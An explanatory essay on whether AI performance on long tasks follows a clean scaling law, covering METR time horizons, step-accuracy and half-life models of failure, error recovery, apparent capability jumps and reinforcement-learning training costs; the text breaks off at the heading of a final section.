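# Scaling laws for long tasks: whether AI performance on them follows a clean law, and how to test for one

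## What would a clean scaling law for task length be?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that predicts how an AI system's performance or cost changes with some resource, such as the amount of computation used to train it. Such formulas work well for language models that learn to predict text, and developers use them to plan large training runs from small ones. It is much less clear whether a similar formula covers task length, which would let someone use results from hour-long tasks to predict what it would cost to train a model for month-long ones. In May 2024 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman roughly this question in the episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman co-founded OpenAI and at the time led the team that turns its raw text-predicting models into usable assistants.

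Patel observed that models could then work coherently for about five minutes. People would next want them to do tasks that take a human an hour, then a week, then a month. Patel asked whether each of these stages would take "10X more compute", as in the known scaling laws for learning from text, or whether a model that had become an efficient learner would go straight to tasks that take years.

Schulman agreed that longer tasks would require more model intelligence and be more expensive to train for. But he was not sure he would expect "a really clean scaling law" unless somebody designed the experiment very carefully, and he thought ability might jump at some point instead. He compared models to people, who probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month, next year or the next century, rather than a separate learning process for each timescale. People describe the timescale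 in language, then try to make progress in the moment towards a goal that may be a month or ten years away. He thought models might likewise have some capabilities that work at several scales. Patel then asked whether training on long tasks would bring human-level systems at once. Schulman doubted it, because models would still have other deficits that got them stuck or led them to make worse decisions than humans.

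Longer tasks could require more training even if the amount followed no formula, so one can accept that claim and still doubt that there is a clean law. The planning analogy weakens the claim a little, because if the machinery that works for a month also works for a year, the extra training for the year might be small. The year before, Schulman had co-written *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023), which reported an experiment that deliberately varied a kind of task length.

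### Power laws, compute and reinforcement learning

Most published scaling laws are power laws, which have the form y = a·x^k. The exponent k sets how fast y grows with x, and the coefficient a sets its level. Doubling any x multiplies y by 2^k. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, a power law is therefore a straight line with slope k, and changing a only moves the line up or down. For a law about cost, the exponent matters far more than the coefficient over a long range. Doubling the coefficient doubles the cost of every task, whereas raising the exponent from 1 to 2 means that a task a hundred times longer costs ten thousand times as much, rather than a hundred times.

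The best-known scaling law describes a language model's loss, which measures its error at predicting text. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) write the part of the loss that training can remove as A·C^(−α), where C is training compute. Each halving of this part takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute, or roughly 90 times for the law that Hoffmann and colleagues measured on language models in 2022.

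Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations. Training compute is what it takes to make the model, which happens once. Inference compute is what the model uses to do a task, and the user pays for it with every task. Patel's question was about training compute.

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used it to train a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. At each timestep the system receives an observation of the game and chooses an action using its policy, a function from the observations so far to probabilities over actions. Each such exchange is called an environment interaction, and a whole game is called an episode. The game returns numerical rewards for events such as winning or collecting resources, and training adjusts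 the policy to increase the total reward. In a long episode it is hard to work out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Training commonly uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that a reward arriving n steps after an action is weighted by γ^n when it is credited to that action. Schulman said people do not need to worry about this discount factor when they plan.

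### Which length?

Researchers use the word "horizon" for at least three quantities. The first is the time a task takes humans. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports a time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines as the length of task a model completes with 50% success, measured by the time skilled humans typically need. The second is the number of steps, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses to measure task length. The third, often used in reinforcement learning, is the span over which training credits an action with later rewards. Hilton and colleagues call this the horizon length, h.

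The three measures give different results for a game of Dota 2, which is short in human time but very long in steps. A game lasts about 45 minutes, less than the first stage on Patel's list. But it runs at 30 frames per second and OpenAI's system acts on every fourth frame, which gives about 20,000 steps. Berner and colleagues compare this with roughly 80 moves for chess, although a serious game of chess can take longer than 45 minutes. The span of credit is much shorter than the game. Berner and colleagues trained the base agent with a discount factor that corresponds to 180 seconds of play, or some 1,350 steps, about a fifteenth of a game. When they resumed training with longer spans, the agent improved, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They could therefore change the span of credit without changing the game. Hilton and colleagues point out that the discount factor sets only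 an upper bound on how far the task requires credit to reach.

Some of these measures differ by a roughly constant factor, which changes a power law's coefficient but not its exponent. For example, Berner and colleagues compute the span of credit as 1/(1 − γ) steps, while Hilton and colleagues set h = 2/(1 − γ) − 1, which is about twice as long for the same γ. Converting hours into steps can change the exponent, because longer projects may have more or fewer steps per hour. If the number of steps grows as human time to the power m, a law with exponent k in steps becomes a law with exponent k·m in hours. If steps and hours have no stable relation, data that follow a clean law in one will be scattered in the other.

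Even counting steps takes care. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a run with 98 actions over 22 minutes whose only effects on the outside world were renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The paper also separates the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realizes, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Using the realized count as task length would put the model's errors into the variable meant to explain them. I think *The Horizon Gap* (2026) is right that the number of decisions a task needs is a property of the task and its environment, whereas a time horizon is a property of the system under test.

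Human time avoids that circularity and allows comparison between very different tasks, which is its appeal in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). But it measures how long tasks take people, and some work that would take a human extremely long is quick for an AI system, while some simple spatial problems that people solve easily are hard for one. A law in human time therefore requires both a regular relation between compute and machine ability and a regular relation between human effort and machine difficulty.

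### Cost, reach and effort

Discussions of scaling on long tasks tend to run together three relations:

- the training compute needed to reach a fixed success rate, as the task gets longer (what Patel asked about);
- the longest task a model can do at a fixed success rate, as training compute grows;
- the score on a fixed task, as the model uses more inference compute.

If the scaling law is clean, the same curve gives both the compute needed for a task of a given length and the longest task that a given amount of compute can handle. If the compute needed for length L is C = a·L^k, then L = (C/a)^(1/k). With k = 2, a task ten times longer takes a hundred times the compute, and ten times the compute multiplies the achievable length by only about 3.2. With k = 0.5, ten times the compute multiplies it by a hundred.

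The inversion holds only if both sides refer to the same success rate, family of tasks and way of training. It also assumes that C is the least compute that suffices, since a wastefully trained model uses more compute than its longest task requires. Scatter in real measurements adds another error. If one fits log C against log L by least squares, and then fits log L against log C on the same points, the two exponents multiply to r², the square of the correlation, rather than to 1. With a correlation of 0.9 the product is 0.81, so taking the reciprocal of one published exponent to estimate the other gives an error of about a fifth from scatter alone.

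*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) distinguishes training scaling, which relates performance to model size, data and compute, from test-time scaling, which concerns computation at inference. If a model succeeds more often when it is allowed more inference compute, then the training compute needed for a task depends on that allowance, so experiments that measure training compute have to state it. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten eventually, but the length of the longest feasible task has no such ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two software engineers. One checks the code at fixed intervals and wants fewer errors within each interval, so better models eventually stop making much difference. The other wants the longest task that a model can finish at a tolerable error rate, and keeps benefiting as models improve. A flattening score on a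 fixed task is therefore no evidence that the longest feasible task has stopped growing with training compute.

### Ten times for each stage

Patel's figures can be used to calculate exponents. Kwa and colleagues count a working month as 167 hours, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) uses the same month and a 40-hour week. If each stage multiplies compute by ten, its implied exponent is 1 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which task length increases.

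| Stage | Increase in length | Exponent implied by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes to 1 hour | 12 times | 0.93 |
| 1 hour to 1 working week | 40 times | 0.62 |
| 1 working week to 1 working month | 4.2 times | 1.6 |

These cannot all belong to one power law. If the exponent of 0.62 held throughout, the month would require only about 2.4 times as much as the week. If 1.6 held throughout, the week would require around 380 times as much as the hour. Patel was asking a question in conversation, so it would be unfair to hold him to his round numbers. But the stages are not evenly spaced, although their names make them sound so, and "ten times for each" therefore does not describe a single rate of growth.

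### What "clean" has to mean

A clean law is one formula with stable constants that fits the whole measured range and predicts results held out from the fit. It need not be a power law. A fixed amount plus an amount proportional to length, a + b·h, would also qualify. On logarithmic axes, the slope of that formula rises from near 0 for short tasks to near 1 for long ones. With positive constants the slope never exceeds 1, so the formula would not support "ten times for each". If a fitted exponent changes across the range, a clean law may still exist with a different formula.

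Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, treat prediction as the main value of a scaling law and criticise previous studies of reinforcement learning, including that of Hilton and colleagues, for not checking it. They trained agents on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, fitted their performance laws on runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations, and compared the forecasts with runs of 10^18. The forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points of win rate in each game. At 10^19 operations, a hundred times the largest budget used in the fit, the forecasts were too high by about 11 points. Whether errors of this size are acceptable depends on what the law is for, so a test needs a stated tolerance.

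A ragged curve may also come from the scoring rather than the task. Zheng and colleagues got these results with an Elo rating, the system used in chess, which they computed by comparing agents' scores on the same game levels. The average score per episode extrapolated much worse in both games. Hilton and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in StarPilot, where an agent needs some skill in aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10 but not much more to score 15 or 20. They instead graded each agent by its intrinsic performance, the least training compute needed to reach the same score with a model of any size in the family.

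A good overall fit can also hide irregularities in part of the range. In Craftax, the larger of two models was ahead at 10^14 operations, behind at 3×10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the agents were losing one skill, fighting enemies, while learning a more rewarding one, finding the way into a dungeon. They left the 10^14 runs out of their fits for batch size and learning rate in that game. Similarly, tasks beyond a certain length might call for a different skill, so that constants fitted to shorter tasks no longer apply. Detecting such a change takes many measured points, which are often unavailable. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models carried out more steps, but they declined to call the trend a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from any one family.

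To test a scaling law of the kind Patel asks about, researchers should hold out the results for longer tasks. A formula fitted to tasks of up to an hour would have to predict the training compute needed for tasks of a day or a week before anyone used it for month-long tasks. We also shouldn't expect the same constants for every kind of task. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a single law covers arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments, and a law for task length could be clean within one family of tasks without giving the exponent for another.

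## Why would longer tasks need a more capable model, and could ability jump?

A long task gives a model more chances to go wrong than a short one. This is the simplest reason to accept Schulman's claim that longer tasks need more model intelligence, and a little algebra shows how much difference it makes. Treat a task as a chain of steps, and let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. Assume that p stays the same throughout the task, that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, and that the model never repairs a mistake, so that a single error ruins the task. The model then gets through t steps with probability p^t. Setting p^H equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the step horizon H, the number of consecutive steps the model can complete at that rate:

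H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a horizon of 69 steps, meaning it completes tasks of that length half the time. Raising step accuracy to 99.9% extends the horizon to 693 steps. The model with 99% accuracy would complete a task of 693 steps about once in a thousand attempts.

When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, ln(p) is close to −e, so H is close to 0.69/e and halving the error rate doubles the step horizon. A test of single steps may barely show the change, since going from 64 steps to 128, for example, only takes a rise in step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. Sinha and colleagues refer to this in their paper's title as the "illusion of diminishing returns", because scores on short tests rise slowly towards 100% while the length of task a model can finish keeps doubling. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk but drew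 the opposite conclusion. On a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", he argued that errors compound in a model that writes one piece of text after another.

The formula relates length to accuracy, but a scaling law would also need to relate accuracy to training compute. Suppose the error rate per step falls as C^(−b), where C is training compute. The step horizon then grows as C^b, and the compute needed for a task of L steps grows as L^(1/b). Under these assumptions, task length would follow a clean law if step errors did.

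The formula also represents a long task as many copies of one kind of step, but real projects may require skills that short tasks never use. Schulman suggested to Patel that even after models learned to stay coherent for long periods, human experts doing research might still have better taste or deal better with ambiguity. METR (2026), discussing the limitations of its time-horizon measure, notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, whereas its test tasks are self-contained. High step accuracy on hour-long tasks would not show whether a model has these additional skills.

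### A task with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues gave language models a long addition exercise to study step errors separately from planning. Each model received a dictionary of common five-letter English words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one of these words, looked up its number and added it to a running total that started at zero. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the model only had to execute it.

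They ran the exercise on two families of open models, Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is the usual measure of its size. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, and within each family the larger models kept going for more turns. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the share of runs still free of errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. To fall that fast, its accuracy must have averaged no more than about 95.5% per turn over error-free runs, so its near-perfect first step was a poor guide to later ones.

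The larger models did better even though the task needed no extra knowledge or harder reasoning. Sinha and colleagues considered whether a large model contains several redundant circuits for the same operation, which would cancel out each other's errors. They tried to imitate this by combining several answers from one model, but did not reproduce the gains from size. They declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family. That seems right, since fitting a curve with two or three constants would leave almost no data to test it on. Training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so model size is an incomplete measure of it.

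Accuracy per turn declined as the exercise went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the model's previous total, right or wrong, so one early mistake carried forward could not alone explain the decline. They considered whether the growing text might be harder to handle or the model might be reacting to its own mistakes in that text. To separate the two explanations, they rewrote the record of earlier turns, inserting wrong answers at chosen rates. With an entirely correct record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. It dropped further as they inserted more errors. They call the effect of these errors self-conditioning, and suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation, since a record full of errors makes another error likely.

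Increasing model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they still deteriorated when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop, which are more realistic tests of AI agents. Self-conditioning cannot explain the short step horizons in the addition exercise, however, because they counted a run as a success only if it contained no errors, and in such a run the model has no mistakes of its own to react to. It matters for tasks in which a model could still succeed after an error, because the first error makes others more likely.

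Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reinforcement learning had trained to "think", or write out reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have shifted them from producing likely continuations toward producing correct results. But their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, and removing earlier turns from the text given to non-thinking models also reduced self-conditioning. The thinking models may therefore avoid it partly by ignoring their old mistakes. Asking models to check their own answers did not eliminate self-conditioning completely.

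Thinking also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the largest number of words that a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six. Its thinking counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, could add more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the step-horizon formula applied, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one error in 9,750 steps and a 50% horizon of about 6,800. That conversion is doubtful because a model may add the numbers in groups instead of one after another. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn additions could in theory be done in parallel.

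### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same algebra to METR's tests, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Statisticians call this chance a hazard rate in survival analysis, the study of how long things last. If the hazard rate is constant, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as radioactivity does over time, and the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

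This model is appealing because it has only one constant for each agent and does not depend on how anyone divides a task into steps. It also predicts that the 50% horizon should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon, which is easy to check. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 59 minutes and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's results as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 10.7.

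There are reasons not to rely heavily on this one ratio. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. From an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, the half-life model predicts a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, which is outside the interval but not far below it, and the 27-minute figure is uncertain too. The two horizons are also not separate measurements. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, both come from one logistic curve fitted to an agent's results, so their ratio measures how steep that curve is. METR warns that better results on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because the curve has too few constants to fit its two ends separately.

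Ord had claimed only that a constant hazard rate roughly fit one set of tasks, and said that it still needed a formal comparison with other curves. He also noticed that it did not fit humans, who succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Ord put the half-life prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%, which comes from halving the success rate each time the task length doubles. His model actually squares the rate with each doubling, which gives about 0.4%, so the human results depart from a constant hazard even more than he thought. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

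By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind about AI agents as well. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis based on the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the timescale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The predicted ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is 3.1 when k = 1 and 6.6 when k = 0.6. A ratio of 10.7 would need a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like k for this reason, and was puzzled when its estimate was similar to those of other agents.

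The choice of curve matters most when a user needs high reliability. If an agent has a 50% horizon of five hours, its 99% horizon would be a little over four minutes with a constant hazard, but only about 15 seconds on a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, although its estimate of the 99% horizon is about 20 times longer. METR's tests contain too little data to decide between them.

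The shape may matter less for a scaling law. If k is the same for every AI model and only λ changes, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% all grow by the same factor. A law fitted at one success rate would then have the right exponent for the others, and only the coefficient would differ. Ord found that k had changed little as models improved, which supports treating it as constant. Opus 4.5 may be an exception, since The Decoder reports that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models. If the 80% horizon really is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, the exponent depends on the success rate.

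### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The hazard can fall even if the agent does not change during a task, because some tasks are harder than others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his original paper. The success curve would have the same shape if the agent became more reliable after surviving the start of a task, perhaps because it had found a good approach, so the curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

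Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. Averaged over both kinds, the agent has an 80% horizon of about 40 minutes and a 50% horizon of about three hours, a ratio of 4.5. The average hazard also falls, from 0.37 per hour at the start to 0.12 after three hours, because by then the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones. The ratio test can therefore rule out one half-life shared by all tasks, but not a separate half-life for each.

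METR's tests do seem to contain differences of this size. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a statistical model in which tasks that take humans equally long can differ in difficulty. A sizeable share of the tasks were as hard as typical tasks 22 times longer. Moss concluded that the 80% horizon for a task picked at random was about a tenth of the horizon for a task of average difficulty. For what appears to be Opus 4.5, the two horizons were about 5 and 110 minutes.

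METR's researchers disputed the lower figure in the comments. They estimated that model's 80% horizon at 42 minutes on an enlarged set of tasks, and argued that their curve already accounts for most of the variation in difficulty because they fit it to all the tasks together. One commenter who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Because the 80% horizon can change this much with the analysis, it is a weak basis for rejecting a model of how agents fail.

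Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that any logistic horizon curve of METR's type with a ratio of 4 or more between the 50% and 80% horizons could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is 10.7, well above 4. The same curve could even come from tasks in which the hazard rises, if difficulty varies enough between them. The fits that led Ord to give up the constant-hazard model therefore do not show that the hazard falls within a task.

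Running each task more than once shows how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. Suppose an agent solves half of all one-hour tasks. If every run has an independent 50% chance of success, two runs on the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time.

This gives a test of the half-life model that allows for differences in task difficulty. If the hazard is constant, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same risk as one run of an equally difficult four-hour task. The horizon for succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon, and shorter still if the hazard falls. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which that horizon was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, which suggests that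 the hazard rises.

Zhao's own estimates, which mostly rest on pairs of runs, also gave no sign of a falling hazard for any model. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, all five of the strongest models in METR's first data release showed a rising hazard, as did three of the five strongest in the second. But the rising hazard disappeared in all ten models when Zhao kept only tasks whose lengths came from timing people rather than from estimates. The method also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, which these data cannot confirm. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao reports that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code.

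Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. Errors might accumulate within a task, or a task's difficulty for an AI agent might grow faster than the time a human needs to complete it. METR's data cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody has run the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues could vary the length of their exercise, and accuracy declined as it continued, but the exercise was adding numbers, which is very different from software engineering. For now, the half-life model is a reasonable first approximation, but its central assumption has not been tested on realistic tasks.

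### Repairing errors

All these calculations assume that a model cannot recover from an error. Schulman told Patel that he expected better models to be better at recovering when something goes wrong, whereas the models of 2024 might get stuck. He thought a strong model would need only a little training data for this, or could generalise from its other abilities.

Recovery can be added to the step-horizon formula with one more number. Let c be the share of errors that the model notices and repairs before they do harm. Only the remaining errors ruin the task, so the harmful error rate is e(1 − c). At a success rate of 50%, the step horizon becomes approximately

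H ≈ 0.69 / (e(1 − c))

A model that makes an error in one step out of a hundred (e = 0.01) has a horizon of 69 steps if it repairs none of its errors, 693 if it repairs 90%, and 6,931 if it repairs 99%. As c approaches 1, the horizon grows without limit, although the model still makes errors at the same rate. On this account, an agent that can finish very long projects may be no more accurate at each step than one that cannot.

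The horizon can grow without limit without jumping, though. Whether it jumps depends on how c changes with training compute. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts the unrepaired share, 1 − c, by the same factor, the horizon follows a power law. Its exponent is the sum of the exponents for making fewer errors and for repairing more of them. Recovery would then make the horizon grow faster, but the growth would still follow a clean power law.

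A jump needs c to reach 1, or come very close to it, at some finite amount of compute. Suppose that c rises from 0 by 0.3 with every tenfold increase in compute, while e stays at 0.01. The horizon goes from 69 steps to 99, then to 173, then to 693. Before the next tenfold increase is complete, c reaches 1 and the horizon becomes infinite. A power law fitted to the first three results would predict about 250 steps for the fourth and would miss the growth that follows. The example is invented, but it shows how a capability could improve steadily while the length of feasible tasks increases sharply.

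Some errors cannot be repaired, and they put a ceiling on the horizon. An agent cannot unsend a message to the wrong person, and it will not fix a mistake that leaves no visible trace. If one error in twenty is of this kind, c cannot exceed 0.95, and a model with e = 0.01 can extend its horizon past 1,386 steps only by making fewer errors. The ceiling should be higher for software, which can be tested and changed back, than for work whose mistakes take effect at once.

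The formula also assumes that repairs are quick and leave the model as reliable as before. Self-conditioning violates the second assumption, since a mistake that stays in the record makes the next one more likely. A model that doesn't self-condition is more likely to recover, so the change that Sinha and colleagues saw with thinking could matter a good deal on long tasks. DeepSeek-R1 was trained differently from DeepSeek-V3 and used more computation to answer. The leap between them may look like a phase transition, but it is little evidence of what happens when a developer adds compute to the same method.

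### Does general ability imply an unlimited horizon?

Schulman's comparison with human planning gives a different reason to expect phase transitions. If a model acquired mental machinery that works at every timescale, it might go from short tasks to much longer ones without learning each length separately.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, develops a similar idea in *Beyond the Last Horizon*. The group observes that a bad programmer can write neither short nor long programs, while a good one can write both. People manage long projects by dividing them into smaller goals, which takes memory, organisation, planning and the ability to learn new skills along the way. Once an AI system has these general skills, it should need few new ones to handle even longer tasks. The group expects that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes more new skills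 than going from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks, although the two ratios are similar. The time horizon would then grow superexponentially, with each doubling coming faster than the last.

In its note, METR considers it a good argument that artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human intellectual ability, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth in the horizon must eventually become superexponential. If that is right, a power law would have to fail before AI reached that point, because it gives a finite horizon for every finite amount of compute.

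A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objected that any AI system is finite and so must have a finite horizon, even if it grows to thousands of years. The step-horizon formula supports the objection, because any harmful error rate above zero gives a finite H. Another difficulty is that the time horizon is defined by success on tasks of a given human length, and people fail at long tasks too. By METR's measure, the people it tested had a horizon of only about an hour. The AI Futures Project attributes this to people giving up on long artificial tasks for limited pay, which is plausible. Still, a system that only matched those people would have scored about an hour, not infinity.

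The general-skills argument survives these objections in a weaker form: it gives a reason to expect each further doubling to be easier than the last, without requiring the horizon to become infinite. But it doesn't establish at what task length this effect begins or how strong it is. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing the constant that controls the effect can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for estimating that constant. When Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, questioned the evidence for superexponential growth, one of the forecasters replied that the superexponential option rested mainly on conceptual reasons, not existing measurements.

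Moss tried the most extreme version, a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a particular date. METR's data barely changed the estimate of that date from the one implied by the starting assumptions, so they are not evidence for or against such a jump.

### Sudden scores from smooth gains

An apparent jump can also come from the way researchers score a task. The best-known version of this argument is *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023). Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. The paper argued that many of these apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that performance on the same tasks improved gradually when scored with partial credit.

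The step-horizon formula reproduces the effect. Each row in the table below has half the error rate of the row above, while the task stays the same and the model never repairs its errors.

| Error rate per step | Success on a 100-step task | Step horizon at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 8 |
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 |
| 2% | 13% | 34 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 |

The horizon in the last column doubles in every row, but anyone who tested only the 100-step task would see models go from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding within a few halvings. The scoring explains this apparent jump, although the change would still be real for a user who needs exactly 100 steps.

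This reply works well against sudden rises in the score on one task, but less well against the jump Schulman had in mind, which was in the length of task a model can handle. If errors fall smoothly, a plot of the step horizon against the error rate on logarithmic axes is a straight line. If the horizon still jumped as developers added compute to the same training method, the 50% threshold could not explain the jump, because the same threshold applied before it.

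To separate the two readings, researchers would have to measure errors and repairs directly in a series of models trained in the same way with increasing compute. They could insert mistakes into an agent's work, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals, and count how many the agent finds and corrects. If the rate of harmful errors falls smoothly while scores on long tasks jump, the jump comes from the scoring. In a real transition, the harmful error rate would itself drop abruptly at some level of compute, and the 50% and 80% horizons would both rise sharply at the same point. Measuring e and c separately would also show whether the model had stopped making mistakes or had learned to recover from them.

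## Why would longer tasks cost more to train?

To do longer tasks, a model must make fewer errors and correct them better, and each improvement may also cost more to train. In reinforcement learning on whole tasks, length can raise the cost in four ways. Each attempt takes longer to run, a reward for the outcome provides little information, it becomes harder to tell which actions earned the reward, and an unskilled agent may almost never earn one. The first three raise the cost roughly in proportion to length, or at worst to its square, while the fourth raises it exponentially.

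### Longer attempts, no extra feedback

Suppose a training run needs a thousand attempts at a task, and the agent takes 100 actions in each. If the task becomes ten times longer and the number of attempts stays the same, the total rises from 100,000 actions to a million. Training compute is then proportional to task length, provided every action uses the same amount. For a language model it can rise somewhat faster, because the model has to process a longer preceding text for each word it generates.

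A longer attempt uses more compute, but it doesn't teach the model more if the reward depends only on the final result (an outcome reward). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took ten actions or ten thousand. It carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt yields about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain anyway. A score with 16 equally likely grades would carry four bits, but that limit doesn't rise with length either. By contrast, a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every word, so a text ten times longer gives ten times the feedback.

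The one-bit limit therefore explains why developers cannot make up for longer attempts by running fewer of them, but it does not add to the compute each attempt needs. Given both effects, we would expect training compute to grow in proportion to task length.

### Which action helped?

Credit assignment also gets harder as attempts get longer. Suppose each action adds an independent random amount to the final score, and the training algorithm credits every action with the whole score. In a 100-step task, the algorithm must then compare an action with an alternative using scores that also vary because of the other 99 actions. The variance of the score grows with the number of actions, and so does the number of comparisons needed for a given confidence. Judging an action therefore takes about ten times as many comparisons in a 100-step task as in a 10-step task.

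How fast compute grows with task length depends on how often the same decision comes up. If it comes up at every step, an attempt ten times as long contains ten times as many comparisons, so the number of attempts stays about the same and compute grows in proportion to length. If the decision comes up only once per attempt, training needs ten times as many attempts, each ten times as long, so compute grows with the square of length. Most real tasks probably contain both kinds of decision. Hilton and colleagues isolated the effect of credit assignment by varying only the horizon length h.

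### Waiting for the first success

An agent can learn from an outcome reward only if it sometimes succeeds. With step accuracy p and no repairs, an attempt at a task of h steps succeeds with probability p^h. The first success then takes p^(−h) attempts on average. With p = 0.9, the numbers are:

| Steps (h) | Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts to first success | Total steps, if every attempt runs to the end |
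|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 29 |
| 50 | 0.52% | 194 | 9,700 |
| 100 | 0.0027% | 37,649 | 3.8 million |

The number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the task, multiplying by 2.9 for every ten extra steps. A 100-step task takes 13,000 times as many attempts as a 10-step task, and a 1,000-step task would take more than 10^45 attempts.

An agent succeeds half the time on tasks as long as its step horizon, so its first success at that length takes two attempts on average. At twice that length it takes four, and at ten times that length 1,024. The expected number of attempts therefore depends on the task's length relative to the agent's step horizon. Raising p to 0.99 lengthens the horizon enough that the first success on the 100-step task takes only 2.7 attempts on average.

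The exponential cost therefore arises when a developer trains a model directly on tasks much longer than it can handle. It nearly disappears if the developer starts with a model that already gets most steps right, or lengthens the tasks gradually, as a training curriculum does. We can therefore infer little from it about the cost of training for long tasks with a better method.

### Cotra's multiplier

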